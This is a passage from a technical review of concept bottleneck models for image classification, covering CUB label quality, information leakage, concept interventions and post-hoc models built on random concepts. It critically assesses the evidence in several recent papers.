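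In independent training, the concept predictor learns from images and their concept labels, while the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. The label predictor first encounters predicted scores when the model is in use. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first and then stays fixed while the label predictor learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

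task error + λ × concept error,

where a larger λ gives the concepts more weight.

How the concept and label predictors are trained affects what a concept score can mean. Suppose the concept predictor gives "hooked bill" a score of 0.9 for albatrosses and 0.6 for gulls, which also have hooked bills. An independently trained label predictor was trained only on zeros and ones, so it has not learned that 0.6 means "gull". A sequentially trained one can learn this. Joint training can also adjust the concept predictor to give different species different scores, as long as the concept error stays low.

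According to Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, joint training gives the best task accuracy and independent training gives the best concept accuracy. On CUB, however, joint training can do well on both. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a joint concept bottleneck model that predicted 94.8% of the concepts and 72.6% of the species correctly. Guessing the species would give 0.5% accuracy.

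### One list of concepts for every bird of a species

For the original CUB labels, one Amazon Mechanical Turk worker per photograph marked which of 312 attributes the bird had and how certain the answer was. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with a majority vote within each species, so that every photograph of a species got an attribute if most of them had it, and none did otherwise. A bird photographed with its legs under water is therefore still labelled with a leg colour, and a female may be labelled with the plumage of the more numerous males. They then dropped the attributes that few species had, which left 112 concepts.

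Saralajew and colleagues found that the vote agrees with the worker's label for about 82% of image–concept pairs, so the two disagree on about 20 of the 112 concepts in an average photograph. In just under two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species list lacks. Keeping only the answers that workers had marked as most certain raised agreement to just 84%.

Labels of this kind make concept accuracy weak evidence that a model detects concepts. Suppose a model only recognises species and looks up each species' concepts in a table. If it names the right species 72.6% of the time, and the species it wrongly names share 81% of their concept labels with the right one, its concept accuracy is 0.726 + 0.274 × 0.81, or 94.8%. The joint CBM got the same score, which is consistent with lookup but doesn't prove it.

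The baseline for guessing is also high. The 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the options in each group as mutually exclusive. If so, a bird has at most 28 of the concepts, and a model that marks every concept "absent" is right at least 75% of the time.

Separate test images do not solve the problem, because every test image has exactly the same concept labels as the training images of its species. Saralajew and colleagues used 4,796 images for training, 1,000 for deciding when to stop training, and 5,794 for testing, with no overlap. Holding out whole species would be a better test, because a model cannot have memorized the concept labels of a species that was not in its training data.

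Saralajew and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts that are not visible in the image. The workers also made mistakes, and a vote can correct them. In the paper's appendix, a CBM trained on the workers' labels for individual images, without ever seeing the vote, agreed with the vote on 84.1% of pairs but with the workers' labels on only 80.0%. The model had either averaged out the workers' errors or learned what is typical of each species. In both cases, 82% is not a firm limit for a model that predicts concepts only from what the image shows. A score of 94.8% is still hard to reach that way, because so many legs and tails are out of sight.

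### How many species the true concepts identify

If a CBM uses only its concepts, it should not do much better than a classifier that receives the true concepts. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to predict the species from the workers' labels for each image. The best, a small neural network, got 37.5% right. With the voted labels, a lookup table would get 100%, because each species has a unique list of concepts. How well the 112 concepts can identify species therefore depends on which labels one counts as true.

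The 37.5% is a rough reference and not an upper limit. There are only about 24 training images per species, the workers' labels contain errors, and a score of 0.8 can reflect visible detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Still, the trained models are far above it:

| Model | Concept labels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species from scores | Species from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
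| Joint CBM | Species vote | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | Species vote | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Joint CBM | Per image | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | Per image | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model (CEM), a popular variant, represents each concept by 16 numbers and computes from them the single score that a user sees. Its label predictor receives all 16 numbers, so it can use information that the score does not show. To measure this, Saralajew and colleagues fitted new linear classifiers that predict the species from the scores alone. The last two columns of the table show the results. With per-image labels, the classifier fitted to the CEM's scores reached 52.2% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for the CEM itself. A linear classifier that received the 16 numbers for each concept reached 68.6%, so those numbers contain information about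 the species that the scores leave out.

The joint CBM is a useful control because its label predictor receives only the scores, so no information can bypass them. The same test still gives it a gap of 3.6 points with voted labels and 1.0 with per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that differences in training might account for part of this. The CEM's gap of 7.2 points with voted labels is only about twice the joint CBM's. Its gap of 15.3 points with per-image labels is much better evidence that information bypasses the scores.

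The CBM has no bypass, but its scores contain more information about the species than the concept labels do. Even when rounded to 0 or 1, the scores identify 52.1% of the birds, compared with 37.5% for the workers' labels. Researchers often recommend rounding to remove surplus information, but here it removes only a small part.

### Leakage in an example with four species

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025) defines this surplus, called leakage, as the model's task accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. If 37.5% is close to the best possible, the CBM with per-image labels has a leakage of about 21 points. With the voted labels, which most papers on CUB use, the best possible predictor is always right, so every model's leakage is zero by this definition.

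Other measures count information in bits. Moreau and colleagues give two formulas, which they credit to earlier work. Concept-task leakage compares what a predicted concept ĉ and the true concept c reveal about the class y:

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)).

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and H is the uncertainty about a quantity before anything is known. Inter-concept leakage asks whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do:

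ICL = max(0, (I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) − I(c₁; c₂)) / √(H(ĉ₁)·H(ĉ₂))).

If four species, A, B, C and D, are equally common, identifying one takes 2 bits, so H(y) = 2. Only A and B have curved bills, so the true concept narrows four species to two and supplies 1 bit. A model's score for "curved bill" might always be 0.9 for A, 0.7 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. With a cut-off at 0.5, its concept accuracy is 100%. But the score also identifies the species completely, so it supplies 2 bits, and the concept-task leakage is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5.

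Suppose a second concept, "red wing", is true of A and C, with scores of exactly 1 and 0. The true concepts carry no information about each other, because one of the two curved-bill species has red wings and so does one of the others. However, the bill score carries 1 bit of information about the wing concept, enough to determine whether the wing is red. The inter-concept leakage is therefore 1 / √(2 × 1), or 0.71.

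Both measures can miss a bad explanation. If the model recognised each species by its head and then output exactly 1 or 0 for "curved bill" according to the species list, its output would supply 1 bit, the same as the true concept. Its concept-task leakage would be zero, even though it did not use the bill.

A model can also score zero because its concepts play no part in its prediction. Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark in which the correct rule is known. The inputs are pictures of fictional robots of two types, and parts such as the shape of the feet determine the type. They trained four architectures on the same incomplete list of concepts and measured leakage for one training run of each:

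| Measure | Standard CBM | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-task leakage | 0.052 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.002 |
| Inter-concept leakage | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.000 |

ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over embeddings. ECBM, an energy-based model, learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together. Its concept scores have little leakage, but they don't explain how it reaches its label, because it predicts the label directly from the image until someone corrects a concept. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept terms in its training objective, its accuracy rose in all four runs, by 8 points on average.

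A leakage score, like probe accuracy, does not show what information a model uses. The standard CBM has some leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues found that rounding its concept scores did not change its accuracy, so the label predictor made no use of the extra information in those scores.

### Body concepts predicted from the head

A leakage score cannot show which part of a photograph a concept score depends on. To control this, Saralajew and colleagues used BagNet, an image network that processes small patches separately. Each concept score came from the single patch that best matched the concept, so the rest of the bird could not contribute. They trained the networks only on the voted concept labels, then fitted a linear classifier to predict species from the scores.

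| Image area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels, joint training | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Using 33-pixel patches instead of the whole image lowered concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29, so most of the information about the species had come from a larger part of the picture than a bill or a wing. Joint training raised species accuracy by 12 points but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, below the 75% a model could get by always answering "absent".

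Because 42.8% is close to the 37.5% from the true concepts, Saralajew and colleagues infer that the patch model's scores contain about as much information as the annotations. The agreement is looser than it looks, because the 42.8% comes from a model trained on voted labels, for which the true concepts would give 100%. When they trained the same model on per-image labels, the figure was 25.2%. BagNet also differs from ResNet50 in more than the size of its patches, as they acknowledge, so the smaller view may not account for the whole drop.

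They also suspected that species information enters through the overall size of the activations. In a separate CBM, they rescaled the activations and the concept weights to length 1. Species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy hardly changed (82.8% and 81.6%). They took this as evidence that size carries information about the class. However, every model in the table above uses the same rescaling, and the first one still reaches 72.1%, so the drop may have more to do with how the separate CBM was trained. The result does show that a CBM can predict concepts with about 82% accuracy and still classify species poorly.

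Because the patches are small, readers can also see where each score comes from. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts in each photograph. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the best-matching patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right part, in pictures 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on the species vote | Trained on per-image labels |
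|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the picture, so for legs and tails the models did roughly as well as a random point, or worse. For concepts on the body, the model trained on the vote usually focused on the head. This is expected, because the species determines all of that model's labels and the head is the best guide to the species. Per-image labels weaken that shortcut, because two birds of the same species can have different labels. Both models used the same images and architecture, so the labels explain the difference.

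To test whether a concept's score depends on the right body part, Saralajew and colleagues blurred that part and measured how far the score fell. In the patch model, the average drop was 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.284 when they blurred an unrelated body part and 0.082 when they blurred a random area. The model does respond to local evidence, but often from the wrong part of the image. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135.

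The CEM's scores hardly changed. Blurring the part a concept describes lowered them by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, blurring an unrelated part by 0.031, and blurring a random area by 0.017. The blur still changed the predicted species for 19.4% of the image–concept pairs, so it did affect the network. The scale could explain part of the small change in scores, since a fall of 0.034 from 0.99 to 0.956 cuts the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a third, from 4.6 to 3.1. Reporting log-odds would settle this. Still, a user who sees only the score would see almost no change in the predicted wing colour when the wing is blurred.

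Saralajew and colleagues summarise earlier tests with similar findings. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found heat maps in which concepts such as leg colour drew on the whole bird. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) masked parts of CUB images for a CEM and a ProbCBM, and concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points whether they masked the relevant region or another one. The masking results are stronger evidence, since a heat map can misrepresent a network.

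### What happens when a person corrects a concept

An advantage of CBMs is that users can correct the predicted concepts. If the model predicts a straight bill but the user sees a curved one, the user sets the score for "curved bill" to 1, and the label predictor recomputes the species. Researchers call this an intervention. They usually test it by replacing more and more predicted concepts with the true ones and measuring task accuracy each time.

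In the example with four species, setting a concept score to its true value can make the species prediction wrong. A bird of species B has a score of 0.7 for "curved bill", and the label predictor has learned to map 0.7 to B. A user confirms that the bill is curved and sets the score to 1, which erases the information about the species that was encoded in the 0.7. The nearest score the label predictor learned is 0.9, which it maps to A, so the prediction changes from B to A.

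Skirzyński and colleagues measured this effect on the robots by intervening on each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changes no concept from present to absent or the reverse, so any loss comes from overwriting the model's representation. They compared it with interventions that supplied the true values. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for correction:

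| Model | Own answers | True answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0 | +27.7 | 27.7 |
| CEM | −18.0 | +9.3 | 27.3 |
| ProbCBM | −17.7 | −6.7 | 11.0 |
| ECBM | −6.0 | +3.5 | 9.5 |

The last column estimates how much the correct values help, excluding the effect of overwriting. By this estimate, the CEM benefits from correct values as much as the standard CBM does, but it loses 18 points when its representation is overwritten. The comparison between models is rough because each model had a different set of robots selected for correction. Unlike the leakage formulas, the test measures whether the label predictor depends on the extra information, and it doesn't require estimating mutual information.

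The voted labels complicate intervention tests on CUB because the "true" value that the tester supplies is the species' majority label, even when it doesn't fit the photograph. Each correction therefore supplies one of the labels that define the species, and the full set identifies it. Rising accuracy shows that the label predictor can use these labels, but not what would happen if a birdwatcher corrected the model from the picture, since the birdwatcher's answers would often differ from the majority labels.

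Skirzyński and colleagues ran a more realistic check with 25 CUB species and the workers' labels for all 312 attributes. Their CBM's accuracy was 39.6% without corrections, 43.6% with one correction per image, 42.5% with up to ten, and 70.6% when they corrected every concept. Correcting the concepts from the image helps, but nearly all of the gain took far more corrections than a user would make. They ran this check only once, so the small differences may be noise.

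Checking the most informative concepts first should reduce the number a user has to check. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one model to predict the class from the first 8, 16, 32 or more concepts on a ranked list, so that a user can stop early. They claim that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, K. If the levels double in size, their theorem requires the chance of needing a further level to at least halve from one level to the next. On CUB, they report that this chance only falls to 0.9636 of its previous value. If that factor refers to doubling levels, the theorem implies that the expected number of checks grows as K^0.95, almost in proportion to K.

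### Whether some leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect, because lists of concepts are almost never complete. If a list lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. It can become accurate only if other information from the image leaks into the label predictor. He therefore asks which kind of leakage leaves the concepts usable.

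His answer is to store the extra information where a correction does not erase it. He splits each concept's representation into a part that a correction overwrites and a remainder. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. First, the remainders, R, must together supply the information about the class Y that the true concepts C lack, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the image. Second, the part that a correction overwrites must contain the information that the concept itself gives about the class.

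Suppose "curved bill" is the only concept on the list for the four species, and its score is exactly 1 or 0. The extra bit that was inside the bill score is now in a separate, unnamed activation, which is 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D. The score and the activation together identify every species. Correcting the bill score doesn't change the unnamed activation, so a correction no longer changes the prediction from B to A.

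To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the task error when all concept scores are set to their true values. The label predictor then has to work with corrected concepts and get anything else it needs from the remainder. He proves that minimising this term satisfies the first condition if corrections are already confined to their own part of the representation. He hypothesises that the training also brings about the second condition, based on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

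The main test uses 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. It compares the leaky model, which has those 22 scores and 500 unnamed activations, with an independently trained CBM that has only the 22 scores.

| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed activations |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The leaky model was also more accurate over the whole range of corrections. Without the extra training term, a model of this kind had gained nothing from corrections, so the term matters. Results were similar on image collections of animals, scenes and everyday objects, so the finding is probably not specific to CUB. These results are good evidence against the claim, made in several earlier papers, that leakage always makes corrections useless.

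The evidence that the leaky model remains interpretable is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models and found that, on average, 4.31 of them were the same. Two ordinary CBMs trained from different random starts shared 4.45. But the largest weights do not show how much the other activations contribute together. If five concepts have a weight of 1 each and 500 unnamed activations have a weight of 0.1 each, the concepts can add up to only 5, while the unnamed activations can add up to 50. The two models would have the same top five even though the unnamed activations could determine every prediction.

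The accuracies suggest that they often do, since the leaky model scores 25.7 percentage points higher than the model restricted to the named concepts. The unnamed activations probably made the difference for many of the additional birds it classifies correctly, so an explanation that lists only bill shape and wing colour leaves out the deciding factor. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that explanations of a model without leakage are also partial when the concept list is incomplete. An incomplete list can't fully explain a bird's species, but it can fully explain that model's output, because the output of a linear label predictor that receives 22 scores is fully described by those scores and their weights, even when it is wrong.

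His tests also use the voted labels, so the concept AUC and the corrections have the weaknesses described above. He says he uses the field's usual measures only to show that leaky models do well on them, and he asks critics to name a measure on which leaky models do badly. Blurring body parts is one candidate, but the patch model shows that a score can depend on the wrong part of the bird without any bypass, so blurring detects a different fault from the one he defends. Saralajew and colleagues agree with him that some leakage can be benign, but they want researchers to identify its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

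A more direct test would be to keep each bird's 22 concept scores, replace its 500 unnamed activations with those of a randomly chosen bird, and count how many predictions change. Reporting that count next to the accuracy would help users judge how far to trust the list of concepts.

The robots independently test whether leakage can make up for an incomplete concept list. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointed or flat, but the list contains only the six foot shapes seen in training, and 40% of the test robots have other shapes. Before any corrections, the CEM classified 85.8% of the robots correctly and the standard CBM 77.6%, so the additional information helped. After every listed concept was corrected, the CEM's lead shrank to about 2 points (87.6% against 85.7%), and neither model did better than an ordinary network without concepts, which got 88%.

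The CEM's embeddings contained the missing information, but the model could not use it well. When Skirzyński and colleagues fitted a probe to the embeddings for robots with unfamiliar feet, it distinguished pointed from flat feet at least 99% of the time. A probe fitted to familiar feet and tested on unfamiliar ones was right between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The label predictor had likewise learned only from familiar feet. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can make corrections unreliable when the data change, but treats the related problem of spurious cues as one that affects neural networks in general. The unnamed information is harder for a user correcting a named concept to deal with, because it has no score to check when it stops working.

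## Random concepts that match the accuracy of named ones

An ordinary concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for its training images, and few datasets besides CUB have them. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) proposed avoiding this requirement by inserting a layer of concepts before the output of an already trained network.

A post-hoc CBM has three parts. The original network, called the backbone, stays frozen and turns an image into activations. A linear layer called the concept projection turns the activations into one score per concept, so each row of its weights acts as a CAV. A final classifier, usually also linear, predicts the class from the scores. Only the concept projection needs concept labels. The analyst can fit it on another dataset that has them, such as Broden, or have a vision-language model label the task images. These labels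 can be similarity scores from CLIP, which U-ACE also uses, or detections from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts.

Researchers have mostly judged these models by their task accuracy. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the models can be accurate even when their concepts have no meaning.

### Faithfulness as low error on the task distribution

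Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection π faithful if it minimises the expected loss

E[ L(π(f(x)), c) ],

where f(x) stands for the backbone's activations for image x, c for the true concept values, and L for a measure of the difference between predicted and true values. The average is over the task distribution. A projection that does well on Broden but badly on the task images is therefore unfaithful.

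This is a narrow use of "faithful". The definition does not mention the final classifier, so a projection can be faithful even if the classifier ignores most of the concepts. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses the word in its more common sense, for explanations that represent the model's internal computation.

The definition also doesn't guarantee that the scores mean what their names suggest. If the backbone's activations contain little information about bills, the best possible bill score is poor but still counts as faithful. A grass detector counts as a faithful horse detector if horses and grass always appear together in the task distribution. The definition does rule out concept scores that work only on separate probe data.

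### Random directions on CIFAR-100

For CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image network as the backbone. They drew every weight of the concept projection from a normal distribution, scaled each row to length 1, froze the projection, and trained only the final classifier. Each "concept" was therefore a random mixture of activations that no name would fit.

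Adding random concepts raised task accuracy towards that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with named concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random ones. The names came from Broden, the general knowledge database ConceptNet and the language model GPT-3. The pattern was the same on CUB, the ten-class CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset. Schmalwasser and colleagues credit an earlier demonstration to Midavaine, Go and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, who could not fully replicate the original method's claim to preserve the backbone's performance.

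The result shows that high task accuracy is not evidence of meaningful concepts. The named concepts may still have been meaningful, since a model with perfect concepts could have had the same accuracy.

The comparison might also differ for short explanations. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the final classifier with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, but they do not report how many weights remained nonzero. Recovering a class from random mixtures usually requires many of them. If each class could use only five concepts, a good "striped" score might be far more useful than any five random scores.

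### How the final classifier can undo the concept layer

Random concepts work because the final classifier can recover the activations from them. Suppose a backbone has three activations, the third of which always equals the sum of the first two, and that its score for some class is 4·a1 − 2·a2. Two random concepts happen to be

c1 = a1 + 2·a2 + a3 and c2 = a1 + a3.

A final classifier that computes 4·c2 − 2·c1 reproduces the backbone's class score exactly. For the activations (1, 1, 2), the concept scores c1 and c2 are 5 and 3, so the classifier's score is 12 − 10 = 2, and the backbone's score is 4 − 2 = 2. If someone had named c2 "striped" and c1 "wooden", the explanation would be that stripes count for the class and wood counts against it. That explanation would be nonsense, even though the classifier's score always matches the backbone's.

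Two concepts are enough for three activations here because the third activation adds no information. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general case under three assumptions:

1. The activations, d numbers per image, lie in a flat subspace with only m dimensions. Each activation vector a can then be written as Uz, where z has m entries and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1.
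2. The backbone's own last layer is linear, so its class probabilities are softmax(Wa). (Softmax converts scores to probabilities.)
3. The K concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix, K is at least m, and σ is a function that one can invert, such as leaving the numbers unchanged.

Under these assumptions, the final classifier

h(c) = softmax( W · U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c) )

makes the same predictions as the backbone. From right to left, it undoes σ, solves the linear equations for z using the pseudoinverse (PU)⁺, rebuilds the activations with U, and applies the original last layer. In the toy case, d is 3 and both m and K are 2.

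Real activations may lie near a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of random projections needed to preserve distances on the surface grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of d. However, undoing such a projection may take a nonlinear classifier. A circle, for instance, has one dimension, but its points need two coordinates, and no linear function can unroll it. The experiments used a linear final classifier, so the flat case explains their results better.

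Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to recover the activations from the random concept scores. Its error fell steadily as the number of concepts grew, as expected from the proof. This shows that the information is available to the final classifier, which needs only what separates the classes and does not have to rebuild every activation.

The same algebra applies to named concepts. Any set of directions that spans the subspace can give the same accuracy, whether someone chose the directions carefully or drew them at random. A test of whether named concepts match their names must prevent the final classifier from compensating for them.

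### The correct rule in place of the trained classifier

Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of geometric objects on a white background. Each object, such as a red striped square, has a shape, a colour and a texture, and the combinations make up 36 classes. A program draws the images, so the concept values and the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes are known.

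They trained a small network to identify objects in pictures with several objects, froze it, and built post-hoc CBMs for pictures with one object. They measured each model's task accuracy first with a trained final classifier and then with an oracle, a classifier that applies the correct rule to the predicted concepts. The trained classifier can learn to adjust for a "red" score that actually responds to blue objects, whereas the oracle always uses that score as the score for red. The oracle resembles the label predictor of an independently trained CBM, as described in the previous section.

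| Concept data and labels | Concept accuracy, fitting data | Concept accuracy, task data | Task accuracy, trained classifier | Task accuracy, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
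| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The row for visually different images corresponds to the usual practice of borrowing concept data. An analyst who fits the concept layer on abstract patterns sees a concept accuracy of 0.98 on held-out patterns and a task accuracy of 1.00. On the task images, concept accuracy is only 0.77, and a reader who assumes the concept scores are correct and applies the correct rule gets the class right 21% of the time, compared with about 3% by guessing. Task accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because the trained classifier can learn to use whatever the scores actually respond to.

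The oracle test is the best evidence in the paper because the rule is exact and both accuracies come from the same concept scores. Few real tasks have an exact rule. For birds, one could take a rule from the species lists in CUB, but the oracle would then include the errors in those lists.

### A cut-off in the wrong place

Concept accuracy on the task images is a poor guide to the oracle's result. Accuracy is higher for the abstract patterns (0.77) than for the pictures in which all the objects share the concept (0.70), but the oracle's result is much lower for the patterns (0.21) than for the pictures (0.99). An appendix table in the same paper gives larger errors on the task data, which Schmalwasser and colleagues do not explain, but the pictures with shared concepts still come last.

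The likely reason is the cut-off between "present" and "absent". Thirty-six combinations of shape, colour and texture require at least ten concepts, for example three shapes, three textures and four colours. Only three apply to any one object, so a model that marks every concept "absent" is right about at least 70% of them. A probe fitted to pictures full of red objects may score red too low in a picture with only one. If it scores red at −1 and the other colours at −3, it marks all of them "absent". Red still has the highest score, so an oracle that compares the scores picks the right colour.

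The same reasoning may explain the results for the two models with CLIP and DINOv3 labels. These labels measure how similar an image is to a concept's name, with no natural threshold for counting the concept as present. DINOv3's concept accuracy of 0.58 would be worse than always answering "absent", yet the oracle classifies 78% of the images correctly from the same scores. Reporting the AUC for each concept would show whether the scores rank the images in the wrong order or are just too low.

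A leakage score is not a substitute for the oracle either. In the paper's appendix, one such score was 0.56 for the model with perfect concepts and 0.41 for the one fitted to abstract patterns. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat leakage and incorrect concept scores as separate problems, because a final classifier can exploit extra information in the scores whether or not they are correct.

### A bound on the error from borrowed data

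An analyst who borrows concept data usually cannot measure concept accuracy on the task images, because that would take the missing labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore apply a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that people train on one distribution and use on another:

J_task ≤ J_aux + ½·d + Ω + λ.

J_task is the expected absolute error of the concept projection on the task distribution, which the analyst wants to know. J_aux is the projection's expected error on the borrowed (auxiliary) data. The divergence d measures how distinguishable the two sets of images are, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 2 (completely separate). Ω accounts for the limited number of examples. λ is the lowest combined error that any single projection achieves on the two distributions.

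Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible. They assume covariate shift, meaning that any given image would get the same concept label in either dataset and only the mix of images changes. A small λ also requires a stronger condition, that one linear function of the frozen activations works on both sets. For example, the backbone may encode stripes on an abstract pattern and stripes on a small square in different directions, in which case λ is large even though the concept has not changed.

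The assumption about meaning can also fail without affecting d. If two groups of people labelled the same photographs for "hooked bill" by different standards, d would be 0 because the images are identical, but a projection fitted to one set of labels would make errors on the other. In a test with Broden and CUB, Schmalwasser and colleagues harmlessly matched "beak" with "bill", but they also matched "body" with "upperparts", which has a different meaning.

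### Telling the two datasets apart

They estimate d by training another classifier, the domain discriminator, to tell the borrowed data from the task data.

1. Take images with the concept from the borrowed dataset and images without it from the task dataset, and fit a probe for the concept on them.
2. Train a linear discriminator on the backbone's activations to separate these fitting data from a fresh sample of task images.
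3. Measure the discriminator's error ε on held-out images, and set d = 2(1 − 2ε). An error of 0.5, the same as guessing, gives 0.
4. To check the estimate, compute the generalisation error, which is the absolute difference between the probe's error on the task images and on its own held-out data.

Divergence and generalisation error, each averaged over the concepts, had a correlation above 0.9 across all pairings of the four image sources in Elements. The abstract patterns had the highest values of both. In the test with Broden and CUB, the correlation was above 0.85.

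These correlations are limited evidence because the pairings include each dataset with itself, where both quantities are close to zero. Broden and CUB allow only four pairings. Suppose the divergences are 0 and 0 for the matched pairs and 1.6 and 1.2 for the mismatched ones, while the errors are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is 0.89, even though the mismatched pair with the larger divergence has the smaller error. If Schmalwasser and colleagues computed their figure over the four pairings, it shows little beyond each dataset's similarity to itself. The result for Elements is better evidence because 12 of its 16 pairings are between different sources.

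The first step is also flawed because the images with the concept come from one source and those without it from another. With striped textures and ordinary photographs, for example, a probe can learn to tell the sources apart instead of recognizing stripes. If Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted the probes in the table this way, the score of 0.98 on held-out patterns may be due as much to the difference in sources as to the stripes themselves. Taking both sets of images from the borrowed dataset would remove this shortcut.

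The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee for large shifts. Half of the fitting data are ordinary task images, so even a discriminator that identifies every abstract pattern will classify that half as task data. With equal samples, its error is about 0.25, which makes d equal to 1. Adding half of d to an error of 0.02 on the fitting data gives an upper limit of 0.52 before Ω and λ are added, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question has an error of 0.5. The linear discriminator also only approximates the divergence in the theorem.

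The estimate is more useful for choosing between probe datasets before collecting any concept labels on the task images. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise matching the probe data to the classifier's data, and the estimate measures how far the two differ. A high value is a reason to look closer, but it does not prove that the concept scores are wrong. For example, a faint border around every borrowed image would let the discriminator tell the two sets apart every time, but a probe that ignores the border would still work well on both.

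### Random and systematic errors in machine-made labels

Labeling the task images with a vision-language model avoids the shift between datasets, but the labels contain errors. The harm from these errors depends on which images are mislabeled.

Suppose that of 100 pictures, 40 show boats on water, 10 show boats on land, 10 show empty water and 40 show neither. One labeller mislabels a random quarter of them. A picture of a boat then has a 75% chance of being labelled "boat", whether the boat is on water or on land, and any other picture has a 25% chance. With enough pictures of each kind, a probe that averages over them learns to respond to boats and not to water.

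Another labeller marks a picture "boat" whenever it shows water. This labeller makes 20 errors, fewer than the first, but a probe fitted to its labels learns to detect water. The probe will miss every boat on land and report a boat in every picture of empty water. More pictures of the same kinds will not correct this.

The experiment on Elements shows the first effect. After Schmalwasser and colleagues corrupted a random 25% of the labels, concept accuracy on the task images and the oracle's task accuracy were both still 0.98. Accuracy measured against the noisy labels was 0.75, about the most a correct model could achieve when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

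To express the difference mathematically, they consider a projection that fits the machine labels c̃ as well as possible and ask whether a small change in its weights would bring it closer to the true labels c. For the standard loss functions, the answer depends on the average over the task images of

(c̃ − c) · f(x),

computed for every concept and every activation. If all these averages are zero, no change would help, and the projection is faithful. This happens if the labels are correct, or if the errors have no systematic relation to the activations.

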